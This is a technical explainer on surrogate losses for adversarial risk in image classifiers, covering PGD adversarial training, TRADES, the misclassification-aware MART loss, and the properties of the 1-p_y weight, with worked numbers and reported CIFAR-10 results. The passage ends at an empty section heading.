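# Surrogate losses for 0-1 adversarial risk: soft weighting by predicted probability and hard selection of examples

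## Adversarial risk, and why its indicator functions have to be replaced

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, usually a neural network, to keep giving the right answer when someone has slightly altered its input to make it fail. An altered input that succeeds is called an adversarial example. The picture looks the same to a person, but the network assigns it to another class. Adversarial training aims to reduce adversarial risk, the share of inputs that an attacker can turn into errors by altering each one within a fixed limit. This risk is defined using indicator functions, which are yes-or-no conditions that gradient descent cannot use. Practical methods therefore minimise a surrogate loss instead, and the choice of surrogate varies considerably between methods.

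### The classifier and its adversarial risk

Take a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (ships, aeroplanes, cats and so on). Let $x$ be an image and $y$ its correct label. The network, with parameters $\theta$, computes one score per class, the logits $z_1(x),\dots,z_{10}(x)$, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10}e^{z_j(x)}}$$

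The predicted class $h(x)$ is the one with the highest probability, and therefore the highest logit. The true-class probability $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct label. The logit margin is $z_y(x)$ minus the highest logit among the other nine classes, so a negative margin means the prediction is wrong.

The attacker may change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, $\epsilon$ is usually $8/255$, or eight steps on the 0–255 scale. The images the attacker can reach form the ε-ball $B_\epsilon(x)$, which includes the clean input $x$.

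An indicator function $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 when it does not. The 0-1 loss is the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}$, and adversarial risk is its expected value at the worst point of the ball:

$$R_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\mathbf{1}\{h(x')\neq y\}$$

The maximum is 1 if any point in the ball is misclassified. In practice, researchers average over a finite set of images instead of taking the expectation.

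### Why an indicator gives no gradient

Suppose the image shows a ship, and the ship logit is 2.0, the aeroplane logit is 1.5 and the other eight are 0. Small changes to the parameters or the pixels then gradually lower the ship logit. The last column shows the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$ (natural logarithm).

| Ship logit | Predicted class | 0-1 loss | $p_y$ | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
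| 2.0 | ship | 0 | 0.372 | 0.989 |
| 1.9 | ship | 0 | 0.349 | 1.053 |
| 1.6 | ship | 0 | 0.284 | 1.258 |
| 1.4 | aeroplane | 1 | 0.245 | 1.406 |

The 0-1 loss stays at 0 through the first three rows, although the classifier is getting closer to a mistake, and then jumps to 1. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the decision boundary, where the two logits tie and the derivative does not exist. Gradient descent would therefore never update the parameters. An attacker who adjusts pixels by gradient has the same problem, because a zero gradient does not show which pixel changes would help.

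Gradient-free methods don't solve the problem in general. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that minimising the worst-case 0-1 loss is NP-hard even at $\epsilon=0$, when there is no attacker. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, likewise treats direct minimisation on a finite sample as computationally intractable.

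Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a differentiable function that stands in for the indicator, usually cross-entropy. Its derivative is $p_y-1$ with respect to the true logit and $p_i$ with respect to any other logit $z_i$. In the first row of the table, these derivatives are −0.63 for ship and +0.23 for aeroplane, so a descent step raises the ship score and lowers the aeroplane score even though the model still classifies the example correctly.

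Cross-entropy also has a formal justification as a surrogate. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that a surrogate for a minimisation problem should lie above the 0-1 loss, so that lowering the surrogate also limits the error. A misclassified example has $p_y$ of at most one half, so cross-entropy in base-2 logarithms is at least 1 whenever the 0-1 loss is 1. This works well without an attacker, but the guarantee is weaker when there is one. Frank cites a proof that no convex surrogate leads to the lowest adversarial risk on every data distribution.

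### PGD and standard adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out what is now standard adversarial training. They put cross-entropy in place of the indicator and keep the rest of the definition:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\;-\log p_y(x')$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds. For the attack they use projected gradient descent (PGD). It begins at a random point in the ball and repeats the step

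$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\Big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{x}\big(-\log p_y(x^{(t)})\big)\Big)$$

Each step moves every pixel value up or down by a fixed amount $\alpha$, in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value that has left the ball back into it. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps and $\alpha$ set to two brightness levels.

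The outer minimization is not convex and the inner maximization is not concave, so there was no reason in advance to expect a good solution to either. Madry et al. supported PGD empirically for the inner step. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points for a handful of images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, though the end points were far apart. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. For the outer step, they cited Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a descent direction for the whole problem. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold when the network is not differentiable everywhere or the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but the training loss still fell steadily.

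The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under the 20-step attack PGD-20. The same architecture trained only on clean images reached 95.2% on clean test images, so the gain in robustness came with a 7.9-point drop in clean accuracy.

The surrogate is now used in both the outer minimisation and the inner maximisation, but the upper-bound argument justifies cross-entropy only in the outer minimisation. In the inner maximisation, the attacker increases an upper bound on the error, and, as Robey and colleagues stress, the error itself need not increase.

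### Natural risk and boundary risk

Adversarial risk lumps together two kinds of failure, and a short argument separates them. Suppose the network already gets the clean input wrong. Since $x$ belongs to its own ball, the maximum over the ball is 1 and the attacker need do nothing. Suppose instead that the network gets the clean input right. Then the maximum is 1 exactly when some $x'$ in the ball receives a different prediction from $x$. These cases exclude each other and cover everything, so for every example

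$$\max_{x'}\mathbf{1}\{h(x')\neq y\}=\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}+\mathbf{1}\{h(x)=y\}\cdot\max_{x'}\mathbf{1}\{h(x')\neq h(x)\}$$

with both maxima over $B_\epsilon(x)$. The average of the first term on the right is the natural risk. The average of the product is the boundary risk, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for the attacker to push them over. Zhang and colleagues introduced this split: adversarial risk equals natural risk plus boundary risk, with no approximation.

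The network of Mądry and colleagues has a natural risk of 12.7% and a boundary risk of at least 41.5%, the difference between its 87.3% natural accuracy and its 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20. Boundary risk therefore makes up most of its adversarial risk. The 41.5% is a lower bound because PGD-20 may have missed some images that a better attack would flip.

Lowering one part of the adversarial risk can raise the other. Zhang and colleagues give a toy case in which inputs lie evenly along a line and the correct label alternates in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural risk, but every point is within $\epsilon$ of a boundary, so its adversarial risk is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the line, but no attack can change its answer, so its adversarial risk is only 50%. Real photographs are much less extreme, but the example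 shows why one might want to weight the boundary part separately.

### The TRADES loss

TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues built on the split, supplies the dial. Cross-entropy on the clean input replaces the natural-risk indicator. For the flip indicator $\mathbf{1}\{h(x')\neq h(x)\}$ they need a smooth measure of how far two predictions differ, and in the usual implementation this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

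$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)=\sum_{k}p_k(x)\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x')}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. The loss for one example is then

$$-\log p_y(x)+\beta\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of instability. (Zhang and colleagues write $1/\lambda$ for $\beta$; some later work writes plain $\lambda$.) The label $y$ appears only in the cross-entropy. The attack inside TRADES tries to change the network's answer, right or wrong, and so it climbs the KL divergence instead of the cross-entropy. It cannot start from $x$ itself, where the divergence is zero and so is its gradient, so the algorithm first adds a tiny amount of random noise.

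Raising $\beta$ trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy, as intended. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a small network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and $\beta=6$, they reported 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 47.04% for the Mądry network under the same attack.

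### Why PGD alone can overstate robustness

Reported robust accuracy is the share of images that one particular attack failed to break. It is an upper bound on the true share, and the gap depends on the attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, $p_y$ is almost 1 and the other probabilities are almost 0, so every part of the cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero and the computer may round it to exactly zero. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant is enough to cause this. This scaling changes no predictions, so the network is no more robust, but PGD no longer has a useful gradient. Apparent robustness that comes from uninformative gradients is called gradient masking.

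Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any one succeeds. APGD-CE is PGD on cross-entropy with a step size that adapts during the attack. APGD-DLR uses the same scheme on a ratio of logit differences, which doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it is the natural check for gradient masking. It tries random changes to the image and keeps those that help the attack.

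The differences can be large. A CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019 had a clean accuracy of 81.30% and kept 79.67% under APGD-CE, but only 40.22% under the full AutoAttack set. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 models without random components, and for 13 of them the gap was more than ten percentage points. The published TRADES model dropped only from a reported 56.43% to 53.08%. AutoAttack has since become the standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) runs its tests on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that by then used AutoAttack to score more than 120 defences.

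Gradient masking can also occur with TRADES. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports repeated training runs on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, changing only the random seed. One run scored 24.41% under PGD with ten steps and 20.27% under AutoAttack, an ordinary gap. Another scored 28.72% under PGD but only 10.42% under AutoAttack. Square Attack alone reduced the second model's accuracy to 12.15%, and an attack that doesn't use gradients should not beat one that does unless the gradients are bad. At $\beta=3$ with batches of 256 images, seven runs in ten showed the problem; at $\beta=6$ none did, and with batches of 128 only one in ten did. The problem is therefore rare at the setting most people use, but a PGD figure for a TRADES-like loss deserves some suspicion when nobody has also run a stronger attack.

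### Counting an error and gating a term

The boundary-risk formula, $\mathbf{1}\{h(x)=y\}\cdot\max_{x'}\mathbf{1}\{h(x')\neq h(x)\}$, contains two indicators with different roles. The flip indicator counts an error, and training should reduce its average. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{h(x)=y\}$ selects the examples for which a flip counts. Its average is the clean accuracy, so training should not minimise it.

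A counting indicator has to go, because the gradient must come from it. A gate can stay. The program merely evaluates it, as it would any if-statement, and the gradient comes from the term behind it. If a gate $g$ multiplies a loss term $\ell$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla(g\,\ell)=g\,\nabla\ell+\ell\,\nabla g$$

and for an indicator $\nabla g$ is zero almost everywhere, so only $g\,\nabla\ell$ survives. The gate switches the term on or off and exerts no pull of its own. The price is abruptness. With a gate that opens only for misclassified images, the ship in the example above would contribute nothing at a logit of 1.51 and the whole term at 1.49. A soft weight, meaning a continuous factor in place of the gate, removes the jump. It also brings the second piece of the product rule to life, so training can now lower the loss by changing the weight as well as the term it multiplies.

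Zhang and colleagues avoided the choice by dropping the gate. TRADES applies the KL penalty to every training image, including those the network already gets wrong. The result is still an upper bound on adversarial risk, but a looser one, because it counts an image twice instead of once if the network misclassifies the clean image and the attacker can also change the prediction.

Other papers replace the dropped condition on the flip term with a different one. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023) proves a bound that counts a flip only if the true-class probability at the attacked input is below one half. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the flip term by $\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}$, the opposite of the condition in the boundary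 risk, and then replaces this indicator with the soft weight $1-p_y(x)$.

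## The misclassification-aware objective: three indicators and their surrogates

Wang and colleagues arrived at this reversed condition through an experiment. Strictly defined, an adversarial example is an altered version of a correctly classified image, so an image the network already misclassifies cannot have one. Standard adversarial training perturbs every training image in the same way, whether or not the network classifies it correctly. The experiment tested whether this distinction matters, and Wang and colleagues used the result to design MART (Misclassification Aware adveRsarial Training).

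### The pilot experiment

*Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* first trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, using ten PGD steps and $\epsilon=8/255$. The network classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. The remaining 13% formed one subset, and an equal number of correctly classified images formed another. The paper then retrained the same network several times, each time changing the treatment of one subset and leaving the other training images alone, and measured robust accuracy on the test set under PGD-20.

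| Change made to one subset | If the subset was misclassified | If the subset was correct |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation during training | Robust accuracy fell drastically | Slight effect |
| Weak one-step attack instead of PGD | Almost no effect | Robust accuracy fell |
| Extra KL term in the loss | Clear gain | Smaller gain |

Wang and colleagues present these results as training curves and do not list final accuracies. The weak attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. The extra term is the KL penalty that TRADES uses.

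Earlier work had found that adversarial training can leave out a small share of its examples without losing robustness. The first row suggests that this holds only for images the network classifies correctly. Together, the two rows suggest that training has to perturb the misclassified images but doesn't need a strong attack to do so. Wang and colleagues concluded that for these images the loss in the outer minimisation matters more than the strength of the attack.

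The difference between the columns could come from difficulty in general rather than from being on the wrong side of the decision boundary, because the misclassified subset contains the hardest training images by construction and most correctly classified images are easier. The experiment did not include a third subset of barely correct images, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

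### From two risks to one formula

The next step was to write the third row of the table into the objective. Let $\hat{x}$ be the attacked input, a point in the ball that maximises $\mathbf{1}\{h(x')\neq y\}$. For a correctly classified image, Wang and colleagues keep the ordinary adversarial error:

$$R^{+}(x)=\mathbf{1}\{h(\hat{x})\neq y\}$$

For a misclassified image they add an indicator for a change of prediction:

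$$R^{-}(x)=\mathbf{1}\{h(\hat{x})\neq y\}+\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq h(\hat{x})\}$$

The objective omits the extra indicator for correctly classified images for two reasons. The pilot showed a smaller gain on these images. Also, when $h(x)=y$, the conditions $h(\hat{x})\neq y$ and $h(x)\neq h(\hat{x})$ are the same, so the extra indicator would count the same error twice.

A gate then joins the two cases. Multiplying the extra indicator by $\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}$ switches it off for correct images, and the average over $n$ training images is

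$$R_{\text{misc}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{h(\hat{x}_i)\neq y_i\}+\mathbf{1}\{h(x_i)\neq h(\hat{x}_i)\}\cdot\mathbf{1}\{h(x_i)\neq y_i\}\Big]$$

### What the added term counts

The first indicator in this formula already accounts for all of the adversarial risk. A misclassified image has an adversarial error of 1 even without an attack, and the second indicator can only add to that.

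Read literally, the added term also counts very little. Since $\hat{x}$ maximises the 0-1 loss, the attacked version of a misclassified image must be misclassified too. The prediction can then change only from one wrong class to another, for example from aeroplane to truck when the image shows a ship. This is impossible with two classes, so $R_{\text{misc}}$ then equals the adversarial risk. With ten classes the added term can be nonzero, but its value depends on an arbitrary choice of $\hat{x}$, because every misclassified point in the ball maximises the loss. These points include the clean image itself, and choosing $\hat{x}=x$ makes the added term zero.

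So the term rewards a network for keeping the same wrong prediction when an image is perturbed, which the definition of adversarial risk doesn't require. Yang and colleagues remark that MART has no theoretical explanation in terms of that risk. Wang and colleagues call the term a regulariser and defend it on practical grounds. The network misclassifies these images even without a perturbation, so minimising the adversarial error on them directly may be too hard. A stable prediction is an easier target, and their pilot experiment had shown that training towards it improved robust accuracy on the test set.

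### Replacing the three indicators

**The adversarial error.** For $\mathbf{1}\{h(\hat{x})\neq y\}$ Wang and colleagues use boosted cross-entropy, which is ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on the most probable wrong class:

$$-\log p_y(\hat{x})-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(\hat{x})\Big)$$

They argue that attacked images require a more complicated decision boundary than clean ones, and therefore a stronger classifier. Mądry and colleagues had used larger networks for the same reason. Carlini and Wagner had used a similar comparison between the true class and the highest-scoring wrong class to build a stronger attack.

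Suppose the true class has probability 0.4. The prediction is wrong if a single wrong class has the other 0.6, but right by a wide margin if nine wrong classes share the 0.6 equally. Ordinary cross-entropy is 0.92 in both cases because it depends only on $p_y$. Boosted cross-entropy is 1.83 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

The extra penalty also makes boosted cross-entropy an upper bound on the 0-1 loss when natural logarithms are used. On a misclassified input, the product of $p_y$ and $1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k$ is at most $1/4$, so boosted cross-entropy is at least $\log 4\approx1.39$. Plain cross-entropy is only guaranteed to be at least $\log 2\approx0.69$, which is too low to bound the 0-1 loss. With two classes, the two terms are identical and the boost only doubles the loss.

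The surrogate for the change-of-prediction indicator, $\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq h(\hat{x})\}$, is $\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x}))$, as in TRADES. This is a looser replacement. If two probabilities move from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the prediction changes but the divergence is only 0.0008. If they move from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.55 and 0.45, the prediction stays the same but the divergence is 0.54. Yang and colleagues, who also use this divergence, acknowledge that it doesn't bound the 0-1 loss from above, so a loss containing it isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound either.

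The misclassification-aware objective replaces the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}$ with the soft weight $1-p_y(x)$, which is large when the network gives the true class little probability and small when it is confident and correct. The stated reason is that training cannot optimise a hard decision. Training can work without optimising a factor that only switches another loss term on or off, but the average of this indicator is the natural error, which training should reduce anyway. Making it differentiable therefore adds a gradient that helps lower the natural error.

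The surrogate for one example is then

$$\ell(x,y)=-\log p_y(\hat{x})-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(\hat{x})\Big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second part. For the attack, MART keeps standard PGD on ordinary cross-entropy, for correct and misclassified images alike. This also settles which maximiser $\hat{x}$ is, since the attack heads for the point where the true class is least probable. When Wang and colleagues had the attack climb the KL divergence instead, as in TRADES, they saw no benefit.

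Wang and colleagues' formula for MART computes the weight from the clean input, although summaries sometimes use the attacked input instead, as does one sentence in their paper. The code in *Friendly Adversarial Training*, a public repository with a version of the MART loss based on theirs, also uses the clean input and lets gradients pass through the weight. Training recomputes the weight at every visit to an image, whereas the pilot experiment fixed its two subsets in advance.

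### The loss on two images

This example uses two photographs of ships and $\lambda=5$, the value in the main experiments. The network classifies image A correctly with high confidence, but it classifies image B as an aeroplane. The eight classes other than ship and aeroplane share the remaining probability equally.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: ship, aeroplane | 0.90, 0.06 | 0.30, 0.50 |
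| Attacked: ship, aeroplane | 0.60, 0.32 | 0.12, 0.72 |
| Boosted cross-entropy | 0.897 | 3.393 |
| KL divergence | 0.237 | 0.137 |
| Soft weight $1-p_y(x)$ | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| $\lambda$ × KL × weight | 0.118 | 0.480 |
| Total loss | 1.015 | 3.873 |

The attack changes image A's probabilities more than image B's, so A has the larger KL divergence. Without the weight, the stability penalty would be 1.18 for A and 0.69 for B. The weight makes B's penalty four times A's.

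Image B also shows how much the surrogate can differ from the indicators. The network predicts "aeroplane" before and after the attack, so the added term in $R_{\text{misc}}$ is zero for this image, but its surrogate is 0.480. In practice, MART penalises any shift in the probabilities of a poorly classified image, whether or not the predicted class changes.

### Stability around a wrong answer

In *A3T*, Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2022) argue that this kind of stability penalty reinforces wrong predictions as much as right ones, because it pushes the attacked version of a misclassified image towards the same wrong label. They raise the objection against TRADES first and say that MART has the same drawback. The problem might even seem worse in MART, since its weight concentrates the penalty on images that the network gets wrong.

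With probabilities, however, reducing the divergence for image B can help or hurt. The divergence falls if the attacked prediction moves towards the clean one, which improves the ship probability on the attacked image from 0.12 towards 0.30, even though the answer remains "aeroplane". It also falls if the clean prediction moves towards the attacked one, which lowers the ship probability on the clean image. MART has no cross-entropy term on the clean image to counteract this, only the weight $1-p_y(x)$, which favours a higher ship probability there.

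Altinisik and colleagues also suggest why the term may help. When PGD attacks a correctly classified image, it moves the image towards the decision boundary and, if it succeeds, across it. When PGD attacks a misclassified image, the image starts on the wrong side and moves further from the boundary. They prove this for a linear binary classifier. A network with enough capacity may then bend its boundary sharply to fit these distant points, and they attribute part of the overfitting in adversarial training to this. In their account, the KL term in MART counteracts the effect of these points and keeps the overfitting from getting worse. If they are right, the added term partly offsets a problem caused by the first term, which would explain why it can help without being part of the adversarial risk.

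### Removing and replacing the parts

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the loss on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, using $\lambda=6$ and PGD-20 as the test attack. Removing the soft weight, the KL divergence or both reduced robust accuracy significantly. The weight helped throughout training, while the KL term helped mostly after epoch 80, when it limited overfitting.

This is evidence for the weight, but removing it changes two things. The loss no longer puts more weight on poorly classified images, and the KL penalty becomes stronger on every image, by a factor of ten where $p_y(x)=0.9$. A fairer test would have tuned $\lambda$ again for the unweighted version. Wang and colleagues did vary $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 50 for the complete MART loss and for TRADES. MART was more robust over the whole range and changed less with $\lambda$. But TRADES also differs from MART in its first term and its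 attack, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight either.

Replacing boosted cross-entropy with plain cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy throughout training. Computing the boosted loss on clean images instead of attacked ones led to severe overfitting towards the end.

They also applied the weighted KL term to a random 0%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images, and robust accuracy rose steadily with the share. They chose the images without regard to whether the network classified them correctly, so the result mainly indicates that applying the term to more images helps, although they read it as support for treating misclassified images differently.

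### The 2020 results

The main comparison used ResNet-18, with $\lambda=5$ for MART and $\lambda=4$ for TRADES. All figures are percentages on CIFAR-10. CW is PGD with a loss from Carlini and Wagner, and max-margin training selects examples by a hard decision.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.44 | 47.55 | 45.98 |
| Max-margin training | 84.76 | 48.33 | 45.77 |
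| TRADES | 82.90 | 50.25 | 48.29 |
| MART | 83.07 | 55.57 | 54.87 |

A 5.3-point lead over TRADES under PGD-20, at about the same clean accuracy, was a large improvement in 2020. The lead was smaller on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 96.48% against 94.58% for TRADES. Wang and colleagues suggest that the method gains more on CIFAR-10 because that dataset is harder and leaves more misclassified images during training for the method to work on.

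They also trained WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network. Altinisik and colleagues later retrained MART on the same architecture with Wang and colleagues' public code, but replaced the boosted cross-entropy with plain cross-entropy. "Best" is the highest robust accuracy during training, and "last" is the accuracy at the end.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last |
|---|---|---|---|
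| Standard adversarial training | 87.30 | 52.68 | 49.31 |
| TRADES | 84.22 | 56.40 | 53.16 |
| MART with plain cross-entropy | 84.24 | 56.27 | 52.22 |
| MART | 84.17 | 58.56 | 57.39 |

With plain cross-entropy, MART beats standard adversarial training by 3.6 points at its best but is no better than TRADES. The retrained model comes from a different group, and small differences in setup could account for a point or so. Still, the figures suggest that the weighted KL term helped about as much as the unweighted one in TRADES, and that MART's lead came largely from boosted cross-entropy. This would also fit the drop in Wang and colleagues' own test, which Altinisik and colleagues put at about three points. Boosted cross-entropy does not specifically target misclassified clean images, and other adversarial training methods can use it too.

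Wang and colleagues checked for gradient masking using the standard tests of the time. PGD-20 succeeded on more images than FGSM, attacks with access to the network succeeded on more than attacks transferred from another network, and the gradient-free attack SPSA did no better than PGD. Later measurements of robust accuracy under AutoAttack conflict. Yang and colleagues measured 51.84% for MART and 54.31% for TRADES in their own training runs, whereas Altinisik and colleagues give 55.69% for a released MART model.

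### Adding unlabelled images

MART also has a semi-supervised version that uses extra unlabelled images. An ordinary classifier trained on the labelled images first predicts a label for each unlabelled one. Training then applies the same loss to both sets, with a separate factor that weights the unlabelled images. With 500,000 extra images and a WideResNet-28-10, Wang and colleagues reached 65.04% accuracy under PGD-20. RST, which applies the TRADES loss to images labelled this way, reached 63.10% but had higher clean accuracy, 89.70% against MART's 86.30%.

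The soft weight means something different here because $p_y(x)$ is now the probability of the guessed label. If the guess is wrong and the network predicts the correct label, $1-p_y(x)$ is large, so the loss treats a correct prediction as a mistake.

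## One minus the true-class probability as a stand-in for an error indicator

MART replaces the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}$ in its objective with $1-p_y(x)$. The two are closely related, because $1-p_y(x)$ is the probability of an error for a classifier that samples its label from the predicted probabilities instead of choosing the most likely class. The same expression appears in losses for mislabelled data and for object detection, so work outside adversarial training provides evidence about how it behaves.

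### The error rate of a randomised classifier

Suppose the classifier drew a label $\hat y$ at random, choosing class $k$ with probability $p_k(x)$, instead of always predicting the most probable class. It would be right with probability $p_y(x)$, so its expected 0-1 loss would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat y\neq y\}=1-p_y(x)$$

One minus the true-class probability is exactly the expected 0-1 loss when the predicted label is drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities. *On Expected Accuracy* (2019) introduces this random draw because accuracy jumps as the parameters change, while its expected value under the draw is differentiable. Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022), in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*, define the 0-1 loss of any classification rule as one minus the probability that it gives the correct label. An ordinary classifier is the special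 case in which every probability is 0 or 1. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) extends the idea to attacks. The attacker looks for the perturbation that makes an error most likely, and the adversarial risk is the average over examples of the largest $1-p_y(x')$ in the ball around each input.

The ordinary classifier can do much better or much worse than the randomised one. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on every image, the ordinary classifier is always right and the randomised one errs 40% of the time. If the correct class gets 0.4 and a single wrong class gets 0.6, the ordinary classifier is always wrong and the randomised one errs 60% of the time. Lowering $1-p_y$ directly reduces only the randomised classifier's error rate, which a bound relates to the ordinary classifier's error rate.

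### The factor of two

A misclassified example has $p_y\le 1/2$, since some wrong class is at least as probable as the correct one, so $2(1-p_y)\ge 1$. If the network is right, the indicator is 0 and $2(1-p_y)$ cannot be negative. Therefore, in every case,

$$\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\le 2\,(1-p_y(x))$$

The inequality fails without the factor of 2, because softmax never outputs a probability of exactly 0 and $1-p_y$ is therefore below 1 on every misclassified example. It is 0.70 for image B in the previous section, the ship misclassified as an aeroplane. No smaller factor would work, since an example with $p_y=0.49$ and one wrong class at 0.51 already requires a factor of 1.96.

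Averaging over examples shows that the ordinary classifier's error rate is at most twice the randomised one's. Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) also state this result in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*. The inequality holds at every point of the ball, so it still holds after taking the maximum, and adversarial risk is at most twice the average of the largest $1-p_y(x')$. Yang and colleagues base a training loss on a bound of this kind.

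For correctly classified examples, the bound can be very loose. With $K$ classes, the model can classify an example correctly with $p_y$ barely above $1/K$, provided the other classes share the rest almost equally. The indicator is then 0, but the bound, which is at most 2, is close to $2(1-1/K)$. This is 1 for two classes, 1.8 for ten and 1.98 for a hundred.

The weight $1-p_y$ can also rank a correctly classified example above a misclassified one. A true-class probability above 1/2 guarantees a correct prediction and one below $1/K$ guarantees an error, but between those values either is possible. Suppose the network classifies an image of a ship, giving "ship" a probability of 0.20 and each of the nine other classes about 0.09. The prediction is correct, but the weight is 0.80. If the network gives another ship image 0.45 for "ship" and 0.55 for "aeroplane", the prediction is wrong, but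 the weight is only 0.55. MART's weight therefore measures how little probability the true class receives, which is only an approximate indicator of whether the prediction is wrong.

Cross-entropy in base-2 logarithms is the other upper bound in use. It equals $2(1-p_y)$ at $p_y=1/2$ and $p_y=1$ and is slightly lower in between, so it is the tighter bound for confident correct predictions. Below 1/2, $2(1-p_y)$ is tighter, though a tighter bound isn't necessarily easier to minimise. At $p_y=0.01$, for example, $2(1-p_y)$ is 1.98 and cross-entropy is 6.64, while the indicator is 1.

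### Gradients with respect to the true logit

For the softmax probability $p_y$, the gradient of $1-p_y$ with respect to the true-class logit is $-p_y(1-p_y)$. The gradient of cross-entropy, given earlier, is $-(1-p_y)$.

| $p_y$ | Gradient of $1-p_y$ | Gradient of cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0099 | −0.99 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| 0.99 | −0.0099 | −0.01 |

When the network is nearly certain of the right class, $1-p_y$ and cross-entropy behave almost identically. When it is confidently wrong, with $p_y=0.01$, the gradient of $1-p_y$ is a hundred times smaller than that of cross-entropy, and no larger than its own gradient at $p_y=0.99$. Used alone as a loss, $1-p_y$ barely changes the network's predictions on such examples. If gradient descent adjusts only the true logit, with the same very small learning rate for both losses, raising $p_y$ from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 19 times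 as many steps with $1-p_y$ as with cross-entropy. Starting from 0.001, it takes about 128 times as many.

Plotted against the true-class logit, $1-p_y$ is a smoothed step from 1 down to 0. Because it resembles the error indicator, it is almost flat at both ends, so its slope is useful only near the middle of the step.

The table also shows that cross-entropy already contains the factor $1-p_y$. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, give a general form of this. They define a soft version of the logit margin, with its sign reversed so that larger values are worse:

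$$s(x)=\log\sum_{k\neq y}e^{z_k(x)}-z_y(x)$$

Cross-entropy equals $\log(1+e^{s})$, and differentiating it gives

$$\nabla(-\log p_y)=(1-p_y)\,\nabla s$$

for the network's parameters and for the pixels alike. Cross-entropy therefore improves the soft margin of every example, with a weight of $1-p_y$. Standard adversarial training already puts more weight on attacked images whose correct class has little probability, before MART adds a weight of its own.

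### Mean absolute error and wrong labels

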